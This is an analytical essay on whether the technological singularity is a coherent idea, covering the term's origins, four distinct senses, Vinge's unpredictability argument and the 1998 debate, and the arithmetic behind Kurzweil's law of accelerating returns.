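# Is the technological singularity a coherent idea? The meanings of the term and the problem of measuring progress

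## What the word singularity means and where it comes from

The technological singularity is the idea that technology, especially machine intelligence, will eventually advance so fast that it transforms human affairs or makes them impossible to predict. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers introduced the vocabulary, economists and philosophers have debated the idea since, and in 2026 several executives of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. People use the word to mean different things, and some critics doubt that it stands for a coherent idea at all. Much of the difficulty comes from what the word meant before people applied it to technology.

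### Singularities in mathematics and in black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere, often because it has no value there. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is impossible. People loosely say that 1/x "is infinite at zero", meaning that it grows past any finite number as x approaches zero from above. If x is the time left before a fixed date T, the formula becomes 1/(T − t), where t is the current time, and the quantity passes every finite value before T arrives.

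Physicists adopted the word for cases such as the centre of a black hole. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the density of matter and the curvature of space and time grow without limit there, and the equations break down. Few people take this as proof that something in nature is infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) treats such infinities, including those in models of economic growth, as signs that a theory has reached the limit of where it applies.

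A black hole also has an event horizon, a surface surrounding the singularity at its centre. Nothing inside the horizon can get out, not even light, so an outside observer never learns what happens there. Quantities grow without limit at the singularity, but nothing need be infinite at the horizon. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, describe a traveller who follows the collapsing matter inward. Once he has crossed the horizon, no force can hold him back, and he is crushed a finite time later. Writers on technology have borrowed from both ideas, sometimes in the same sentence.

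### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing the way people live. This seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term. Near such a point, a function of complex numbers comes arbitrarily close to every value, whereas a function like 1/x simply grows near its singularity. On the next page Ulam likens von Neumann's way of forecasting history to "analytic continuation", the extension of a function beyond the region where one knows it, which fails at a singularity. This is only weak evidence that von Neumann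 was talking about the limits of foresight, because Ulam was paraphrasing, without quotation marks, a conversation at least a year old.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would build an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, linked the word "singularity" to machines more intelligent than people. He later recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his column in the magazine Omni for January 1983. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote there, history will reach a transition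 "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The image is slightly inaccurate. Vinge wanted a place that outsiders cannot see into, but in a black hole it is the horizon that blocks their view. By choosing the centre, he also suggested something infinite.

Ten years later, his essay for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), spread the term much more widely. In it he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the human brain. He also distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who he thought had meant ordinary progress. Vinge saw the creation of minds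 greater than human as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without them the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Even so, the essay combines several ideas. It opens with the acceleration of technology as the central feature of the twentieth century, adopts Good's argument about machines that build better machines, describes an "exponential runaway", and defines the singularity by the failure of our models. Sandberg cites the essay as one that uses several meanings at once.

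The American inventor Ray Kurzweil then moved the emphasis back to acceleration. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that human life will be irreversibly transformed. This is a period rather than a point, and Kurzweil expected progress to reach it along a smooth curve, following what he called the law of accelerating returns. Later academic definitions have tended to be broad. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes an event or phase that will radically change human civilization. This covers both Vinge's and Kurzweil's meanings but doesn't specify what is supposed to happen.

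### Four senses of the term

Four distinct claims have travelled under the one name:

- Prediction horizon (Vinge): there is a point beyond which people living before it cannot foresee events.
- Accelerating change (Kurzweil): technological change keeps speeding up until it transforms human life.
- Intelligence explosion (Good): machines design better machines, which design better ones still, in a rapid loop.
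- Finite-time singularity (the mathematical sense): some quantity in a model exceeds every finite value before a fixed date.

The division is largely an old one. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation that he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted believers in the singularity into three schools, which he named Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of the first school is that change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, from which one can predict fairly precisely when a given machine will arrive. Yudkowsky complained of people who mash the schools into "Singularity paste". His main observation was that the core claims support one another while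 the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That forecast contradicts both the strong claim of the Event Horizon, that no forecast of that period is possible, and the strong claim of the Intelligence Explosion, that progress would by then be far above the old curve.

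Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature. Besides the three schools, which he credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first separating in 1998, he lists self-improving technology in general, the mere emergence of superintelligence, a "phase transition" to a new form of organisation, and a "complexity disaster" in which growing interconnection ends in crisis. He also lists an "inflexion point", at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, and "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time. He remarks that few people, if any, find this last meaning plausible.

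The four senses above are therefore Yudkowsky's three schools plus a relative of Sandberg's infinite progress. Few people defend this added sense, but it belongs here because several respectable growth models reach infinity at a specific date, and because critics keep attacking it. Sandberg notes that the word "singularity" has led many to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Self-improving technology fits under accelerating change, which it is supposed to drive. The inflexion point belongs with the S-curve described below. Yudkowsky fairly objected to counting it as a separate thesis because it defines a moment without arguing why that moment should matter or what would follow from it.

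### The shapes of growth

Much of the dispute concerns four types of curve, which differ in how growth depends on the size already reached. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every unit of time. It grows exponentially if it gains in proportion to its size, or by a constant percentage. In the simplest hyperbolic growth, the gain is proportional to the square of the size, so the percentage keeps rising. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential, but growth slows toward zero as the quantity approaches a ceiling.

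The table shows four quantities that all start at 1. The exponential one doubles every unit of time, the S-curve grows at nearly the same rate at first but cannot exceed 100, and the hyperbolic one would reach infinity at time 10.

| Time t | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | S-curve: 100/(1 + 99 × 2^−t) | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
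| 5 | 6 | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 84 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 10.99 | 1,017 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 9.999 | 10.999 | 1,023 | 91 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91 | no value |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 99.99 | no meaning |

At time 2 the exponential and the S-curve stand at 4 and 3.9, too close to tell apart in real, noisy data. The exponential reaches enormous numbers but always has a finite value, whether at time 20 or at time 20,000. It also has no special date, because its doubling time never changes. The hyperbola grows slowly for most of its course and overtakes the exponential only in the last hundredth of a unit before time 10. Each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before. It takes 5 units to go from 1 to 2, another 2.5 to reach 4 and another 1.25 to reach 8, and the infinite series of these times adds up to exactly 10.

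Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Sandberg gives the example of a quantity whose exponent grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate rises forever, but its value is finite on every date. Evidence of faster-than-exponential growth is therefore not yet evidence of a singularity.

### Each sense without the others

None of the four senses entails another. One counterexample for each is enough to show this, and Sandberg's survey includes several.

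A prediction horizon can exist without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand reset a product's price each period. For some supply and demand curves, the prices are chaotic, and a tiny error about today's price grows until the forecast is worthless. The model involves no technological improvement or machine intelligence. Its horizon recedes as the forecaster moves forward, whereas Vinge's is supposed to stay at one point in history. Another case, which Sandberg calls linear takeover, is closer to Vinge's concerns. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by equal steps and eventually overtakes it, without acceleration or a loop of self-improvement. If Vinge is right that people cannot foresee what greater minds will do, there is still a horizon at the point where machines overtake humans.

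Accelerating change can go on with human beings doing all the designing. Vinge described this case as a glut of technical riches, and he understood von Neumann's remark in the same way. If the acceleration is exponential, no quantity becomes infinite. If the curve is as smooth as the strong claim of Yudkowsky's first school has it, there is no prediction horizon either, because the curve's regularity makes the forecasts possible.

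An intelligence explosion does not require intelligence to become infinite. Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, allows that physical limits would stop the process, but sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near those limits. Machines might go far beyond us in a short time and then level off. Chalmers concedes that this might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical or physical sense, but finds it similar enough that the name is not altogether inappropriate. An intelligence explosion also does not require a long history of accelerating technology. It starts when a machine becomes good enough at designing machines, which could happen after decades of slow progress in the rest of technology.

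The remaining case is a finite-time singularity that doesn't involve thinking machines. From 1960 onward, several researchers fitted the growth of world population to the hyperbola N = C/(T − t), where N is the population, t is the date, C is a constant and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. The formula makes population entirely predictable up to T, which is the opposite of a prediction horizon. Sandberg notes that actual population has departed from the curve since about 1970, but this affects the model's accuracy, not its logic.

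The senses are still related. Vinge expected the horizon because he expected superhuman minds, and he expected progress to run away because such minds would make others like them. Refuting Good's argument would therefore remove one of Vinge's reasons, but Vinge's conclusion might still hold on other grounds.

### Ambiguous, incoherent or false

A 2023 article in Philosophy and Technology ranks the technological singularity among the most obscure and problematic concepts in artificial intelligence, perhaps on a par with mind or soul in the philosophy of mind. It argues that nobody has offered a precise definition that everyone accepts, and that the attempts rely on other unclear notions, such as artificial general intelligence or the intelligence explosion. It recommends that AI researchers drop the concept.

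The complaint is hard to dispute as a description of the literature. Even a single sense of the term can be subdivided. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates explosions by whether better software is enough to drive them or better chips and chip factories are also needed. The implications of the complaint are less clear, because it combines three charges that call for different evidence.

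One objection is that the term is ambiguous. It is, but so is the word "bank", and that doesn't mean there are no banks. Writers can avoid confusion by saying which sense they mean. When they don't, support for one claim gets credited to another. Sandberg points out that historical data on the rate of change can be relevant only to singularities that grow out of a long-running process, and that such data can probably neither support nor undermine an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Yet people use charts of past acceleration to argue for all of them. Critics also confuse the senses when they show that nothing physical becomes infinite and think this answers Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

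Incoherence is a more serious charge. An idea is incoherent if it contradicts itself, like a place north of the North Pole, or if it depends on a quantity that nobody can define. The claim that intelligence will double, for instance, makes sense only if there is a scale on which doubling is defined. Each meaning of "singularity" has to be judged separately, because the lack of such a scale would be a serious problem for some versions of the intelligence explosion but wouldn't affect a formula about population. Claims that are coherent separately can also contradict each other. Someone who forecasts the machines of 2099 from a curve, and also holds that nobody can foresee anything about that period, can resolve the contradiction by giving up either claim.

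A false claim is different from an incoherent one, because a claim has to make sense before it can be false. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The forecast is easy to understand, and the century ended without such a machine. His date was wrong, but that doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea.

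## Vinge's claim that the future becomes unforeseeable

In his 1993 essay, Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. People would also lose the ability to foresee the future and would have to discard the models they use to think about it. Vinge could offer only analogies in their place.

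### The case Vinge made in 1993

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, all but the biological one, depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Mainly because of that trend, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, 2005 to 2030. He thought that extending human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch. He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks in any written intelligence test.

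He then argued, by analogy with evolution, that progress would become much faster. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variations by whether real creatures live or die. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

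This analogy supports a claim about speed, but fast events can still be predictable. Vinge's conclusion that our models fail depends on minds that differ from ours in kind. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and something beyond that "strong superhumanity", though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong form would be like. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

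Vinge knew this difficulty as a novelist. A writer can say that a character is cleverer than any human, but still has to supply the character's ideas. An author can spend a month on a plan that the character forms in a second, but can't write an idea that the author is incapable of having. In the essay, Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effect, as "an opaque wall across the future". He got around the problem in his own novels with the "Slow Zone", which he later described as a region of his fictional universe where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, leaving him with people he could write about.

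### Means and outcomes

Vinge's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Technology will produce an intelligence greater than human.
2. That intelligence will drive events.
3. People cannot predict what an intelligence greater than their own will do.
4. People therefore cannot predict what will happen once it arrives.

One can accept that such an intelligence will arrive and still doubt that it will drive everything. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who took part in a 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, pointed out that humans and bacteria both arguably dominate the Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superhuman machines had different goals from ours, parts of human life might stay as predictable as they are now. Vinge found this kind of coexistence plausible.

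The weakest point is the claim that nobody can predict a greater intelligence. Suppose a novice plays chess against a master. She can't reliably predict the master's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the master. But she can be almost certain that she will lose. If a stronger master takes over, she can be even more certain of losing, although the moves are harder for her to predict.

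She can predict the result without reproducing the master's thinking, because she knows that the master wants to win, what counts as winning, and that the master is much better than she is. "Predicting what it will do" can mean predicting its particular actions or predicting the outcome. Vinge's argument is invalid as it stands, because its premise is convincing for particular actions but its conclusion is about outcomes, and being unable to predict the actions doesn't mean being unable to predict the outcome.

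However, the example doesn't show that we could predict a world of superhuman minds. If a novice doesn't know whether the master is trying to win, to lose quickly or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, she can conclude only that the master will probably succeed at something. If two masters play each other, she can't say who will win. To forecast outcomes among greater minds, people would need to know something about those minds' aims, or find constraints that hold whatever the aims are. Much of the 1998 debate was about whether people can do either.

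### The discussion of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. For two weeks in September, anyone could also join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for technological optimists. Vinge found it interesting that the most frequent criticism was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In his earlier conversations, critics had most often doubted that machines could ever equal people.

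Hanson rejected the idea that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, which doesn't imply that every mind is baffled by any mind well above it. People have a general language and can follow explanations of things they would never have invented, so a creature with human-level cognition could understand a higher mind at least in outline, if slowly. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade gradually into a fog of possibilities, as it always has.

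He also argued that some constraints apply to minds of any kind. One is selection. If many agents compete for resources and pass their dispositions on to their copies, the dispositions that produce the most copies will become common, even if most of the agents would have preferred otherwise. A forecaster can predict this without knowing what any particular agent thinks. Other constraints are economic. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of posts from the email debate, Hanson observed that people have always had far more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change has long been a limiting factor, as it would be for brilliant inventors too.

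Bostrom, another of the thirteen, added that people might know the aims too, since they will build the first superintelligences and could choose their values. He also noted that if Vinge is right and nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it turn out well, because no action taken now has foreseeable effects on it. Nielsen argued that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. It only has to give some futures higher probabilities than others, and physics already rules out a few, such as those with signals faster than light.

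The programmer Hal Finney reversed the usual insect analogy, arguing that people might predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. Insects don't understand human society, but their instincts contain a working model of the parts of the world that matter to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, which often saves it from collectors, and lice and cockroaches have flourished around humans. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because butterflies adapted to large animals over a very long time, and their instincts don't prepare them for a new insecticide.

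On the other side, Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, responded to a paper in which Hanson claimed to derive mathematical predictions of posthuman behaviour from first principles. Clemmensen found the paper well reasoned but objected that it began with unsupported assumptions about a superintelligence's structure and motives. Yudkowsky went further, arguing that our ordinary expectations rest on evolution, familiar physics and the strategic behaviour of mortals, and that none of these would survive. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent.

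These are good questions for Hanson, because selection needs a population of competitors. A single superintelligence that controlled its own copies and prevented rivals from appearing would not be subject to selection. But this only makes his forecasts conditional. He can still say what will happen if there are many agents and not enough resources, and most useful forecasts in economics are conditional too.

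Vinge conceded much in his reply, saying that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and supported the strong version of unknowability only by intuition. He was ready to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Over the previous five or ten years he had also come to find superhumans easier to imagine. Such a being might do most of its thinking unconsciously, as people do, and have a conscious part no deeper than a human mind, so that it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He explained that he had chosen the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This is a much milder claim than an opaque wall, because it allows that what lies beyond can still be described.

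Hanson accepted the milder wording and said that the real disagreement was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now are very hard to imagine. Vinge was claiming that a comparable change would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and that those machines were only decades away. Hanson read the evolutionary analogy as saying that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Finney replied that there might not yet be enough computing power in the world to make a difference. That was a reasonable answer in 1998, but it meant that the record so far couldn't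 support Vinge's timing.

When Vinge wrote again, he restated his two basic points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand. He added that these points left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. This is a little unfair, because Vinge was also saying something about how well people would understand those changes. But "less understandable" is a matter of degree and doesn't identify a point at which people would stop understanding. Vinge's mild claim makes sense and is probably true, but it doesn't describe anything that needs the name "singularity".

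### Whether the horizon recedes

Michael Lorrey, writing on the same list, raised another objection that also applies to the strong claim. He argued that the singularity is a horizon, which nobody ever reaches, because people's minds and tools improve along with technology and let them see further ahead. On this view the singularity has no date, because the position of the horizon depends on who is looking. He thought that some people alive in 1998 already found the civilisation of the internet incomprehensible, while its users found it ordinary and looked ahead to a later singularity.

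Damien Sullivan used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that in one sense the singularity has already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, he noted, yet companies produce them. Large firms already coordinate more thought than any individual can follow. His example also counts against the claim that we can't predict what we don't understand, since passengers who couldn't explain how a 747 works can predict fairly well when it will land.

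Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a receding horizon. He kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. He expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, too large for the ordinary flexibility of the human mind. He also thought that a receding horizon makes sense only if the traveller remains the same person. An embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo has travelled far enough to see what a child sees. If minds can merge, divide and grow, it may be equally odd to say that "we" will understand the posthuman world when we get there.

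The point about identity is serious for anyone who hopes to follow events by becoming superhuman. But it doesn't show that people can't forecast those events, since a biologist can predict a good deal about how an embryo will develop. If only some people enhance themselves, they may be able to see further ahead than before, while everyone else becomes less able to foresee what will happen.

The best reply to Lorrey is that a horizon can move and still get closer. Let H be the number of years ahead that people can usefully foresee. If H is always 20, people in 2000 can see as far as 2020, people in 2020 can see as far as 2040, and nobody ever reaches the horizon. Now suppose that H is 20 in 2000 and falls by 0.8 every year. By 2020, H is 4, so the horizon has moved only from 2020 to 2024, and by 2025, H is zero. If H fell by a full year every year, the horizon would stay at 2020, which is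 the fixed point in history that Vinge originally had in mind. These invented figures show that foresight can run out in a particular year even though the horizon is at a different date for each generation.

Planning would fail well before H reached zero. Suppose a power station takes ten years to pay for itself and a training course takes three. If people can see only five years ahead, the power station becomes a gamble, while the course may still be worth taking. Different plans would therefore fail at different dates, depending on whether people could foresee the outcomes each plan relies on. Rough knowledge of those outcomes can be enough, as it is for the chess novice, who can refuse to bet on herself without being able to predict a single move.

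Vinge's essay contains something close to this reply. He said that writers could once place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but were now running into it "soon". Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a posthuman age, whereas once only galactic ones might have. This is weak evidence, because it shows only what writers felt able to write, and their confidence about the far future may have been misplaced all along. To show that H is shrinking, we would need records from different periods of how often forecasts made five, ten and twenty years ahead came true.

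### If no singularity comes

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, slides for a talk in a series on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that this makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. The concessions of 1998 had evidently not changed how he introduced the idea. The rest of the talk was about the possibility that the singularity never comes, in which case planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. According to Brand's summary of the talk, *Vernor Vinge*, he said that a singularity in the next few decades was still the most likely outcome. In the slides, Vinge calls it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

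Vinge thought software was the most likely reason for failure. He had already sketched the idea in his 1998 reply as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a half-serious rule that the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of usefulness. In the 2007 version, software projects fail more spectacularly as they grow, customers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law then ends before reaching any physical limit. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured elderly nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

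He described three futures that might follow. In A Return to MADness, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, environmental stress helps revive the nuclear standoff, and civilisation may not survive it. In the Golden Age, population falls peacefully and living standards become high everywhere. In the Wheel of Time, disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down, and it recovers each time. Its most valuable citizens are archaeologists and people who salvage old software. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, Vinge considered the Wheel of Time the most probable.

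None of these futures contains a superhuman mind, yet Vinge couldn't predict which of them would happen either. He remarked that "Who knows?" had become a catchphrase of the talk. He said nobody knew how dangerous the nuclear standoff really was, or whether humanity could recover fully from a great catastrophe. He attributed this to a lack of experience, because humanity has only one history to learn from, while doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of patients. He proposed self-sufficient settlements in space, which would improve the chances of survival and, over the centuries, give people many separate histories to compare. Even then, he expected the singularity's central event only to be postponed. He thought it reasonable to suppose that the species would have become something greater some 20,000 or 50,000 years from now.

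## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge thought that accelerating technology would bring people to a point beyond which they could not see. Kurzweil starts from the same acceleration but believes that technology as a whole follows a curve regular enough to forecast from, and he has been giving dates for more than twenty years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his predictions that AI will match people at every task by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and become a billion times more intelligent. Kurzweil calls the 2045 event the singularity.

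### How the law works

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that any evolutionary process speeds itself up. Each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to progress faster. The first cells took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. In his view, technology continues the same process by faster means, as when engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. Investment creates a second feedback loop, because people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself.

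Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each one follows an S-curve, and when it levels off, a different method takes over. He calls this a paradigm shift, and the S-curves join into one long exponential. His main example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, and found five methods in succession: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law covers. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

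Suppose each method improves performance a thousandfold before it stalls. Three in a row give a billionfold improvement, provided a successor is ready each time and has as much room to improve as the last one. Kurzweil's two loops are a reason to expect people to search harder for a successor, and with better tools, but they can't guarantee that there is one to find. In computing, a successor had appeared four times when he wrote, which is decent evidence that another would follow but much weaker evidence for a law of all technology.

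*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that Kurzweil also takes the growth of microchips as a template and extends it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. But the feedback loops that explain the growth of microchips don't extend that far, since they depend on things like investment, which played no part in the evolution of mammals.

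Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they assume today's rate of progress will continue. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the example of the human genome. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics expected the rest to take a century or more. But if the amount transcribed doubles every year, the job is finished during the fourteenth year. The actual project, planned for fifteen years, ended slightly early. The example shows that a linear forecast can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show which quantities will grow exponentially or for how long.

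His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the law and both dates but is more cautious with figures. In 2001, he forecast that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, from the personal newsletter Letters from Prometheus, his own later data fell about a hundred times short of a forecast of roughly that size, a gap of nearly seven doublings. The newsletter adds that the new book still relies on price-performance curves but avoids numerical predictions. Computing continued to improve very quickly, but the law requires the doublings to come ever faster, and they came more slowly than he forecast.

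### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate", roughly a thousand times as much as the twentieth. To get this figure, he assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. This overstates the total, because progress reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is about 14,800 years.

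| Quantity | Each decade at its closing rate | Continuous doubling | Kurzweil's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress in the 20th century, in years at the rate of 2000 | 20 | 14 | about 20 |
| Progress in the 21st century, in the same unit | 20,460 | 14,800 | about 20,000 |
| Calendar years from 2000 needed for a century of progress | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 21st century divided by 20th | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1,000 |

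The method of counting does not change the last row. Ten doublings multiply anything by 1,024, so the claim that there will be a thousand times as much progress this century as in the last only restates the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

In the book, Kurzweil also says that twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years from 2000, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, reads this as a process that doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, "and so on", and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Kurzweil's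 rounded figures make Bess's misreading easy, because the second is exactly half the first.

The larger problem is that the calculation treats a "year of progress at today's rate", which is whatever amount of change technology produced in 2000, as a fixed quantity that can be added up. Kurzweil doesn't measure that quantity directly. He says the rate of paradigm shifts is doubling, and his example is the World Wide Web, which went from invention to mass adoption (use by a quarter of the population of advanced countries) within about a decade. At 1,024 times that rate, something as important as the web would go from invention to mass adoption in under four days in 2100.

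Kurzweil would not find this absurd. He agrees that unenhanced humans couldn't keep up, but he expects scientists a thousand or a million times more intelligent who think correspondingly faster. By his arithmetic, about 98 percent of the century's progress comes after 2045, the date he gives for the singularity. The figure of 20,000 years therefore mostly describes what he thinks superhuman minds will achieve, and it can't also be evidence that such minds are coming.

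### Growth that stays finite

Kurzweil describes growth so steep that it will seem vertical and will appear to "rupture the fabric of human history". In both the essay and the book, he says that growth rates will remain finite and that the apparent break exists only from the viewpoint of people as they are now. Critics often accuse him of predicting infinite progress, and his language encourages that reading.

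Kurzweil's equations also give finite computing power at every date. In the simplest version, computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so growth is exponential. When he adds spending that also rises exponentially, he gets double-exponential growth, which is faster than any exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that even this growth never reaches infinity on a particular date.

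That result depends on the first assumption, which Kurzweil called conservative because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. If computing power instead grew exponentially with knowledge, even the simplest version of the model would reach infinity at a finite date. In 2003, he discussed such models with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had worked with equations of this kind. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential and doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. This is a sensible reason to reject an infinity, but it doesn't follow from the equations. Critics who attack him for predicting a finite-time singularity attribute to him a claim he has repeatedly rejected.

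### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's evidence that acceleration goes back billions of years is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in his 2005 book. It plots major events he chose, from the origin of life to the personal computer. An event's horizontal position shows how long ago it happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, with each division representing a factor of ten. The gap after the origin of life is two billion years, and the gap between the personal computer and the web is fourteen years. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present.

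To answer the suspicion that he had picked events that suited him, Kurzweil made a second chart that combines fifteen lists, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The compilers used different criteria and often dated the same event differently, yet their points form a thick band with the same slope. He concluded that the trend doesn't depend on one person's choices.

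Independent lists protect against one compiler's quirks, but not against a bias that all the compilers share. The compilers all looked back from about the same moment, and people know far more about the last few centuries than about any few centuries in the age of the dinosaurs. People also care more about recent events, because those events made the world they live in. The lists are also not fully independent. Two of the fifteen come from the physicist Theodore Modis, who, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, had combined twelve other sources with his own.

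Kurzweil's choice of axes can also make events appear to accelerate when they don't. Suppose a woman of seventy lists the events that stand out in her life: leaving home 50 years ago, moving abroad 20 years ago, retiring 8 years ago, a knee operation 3 years ago and a new neighbour last year. The gaps are 30, 12, 5 and 2 years. Each is about six-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present, so on Kurzweil's axes they make a nearly straight line. They do so because she remembers smaller things from recent years, not because her life is accelerating.

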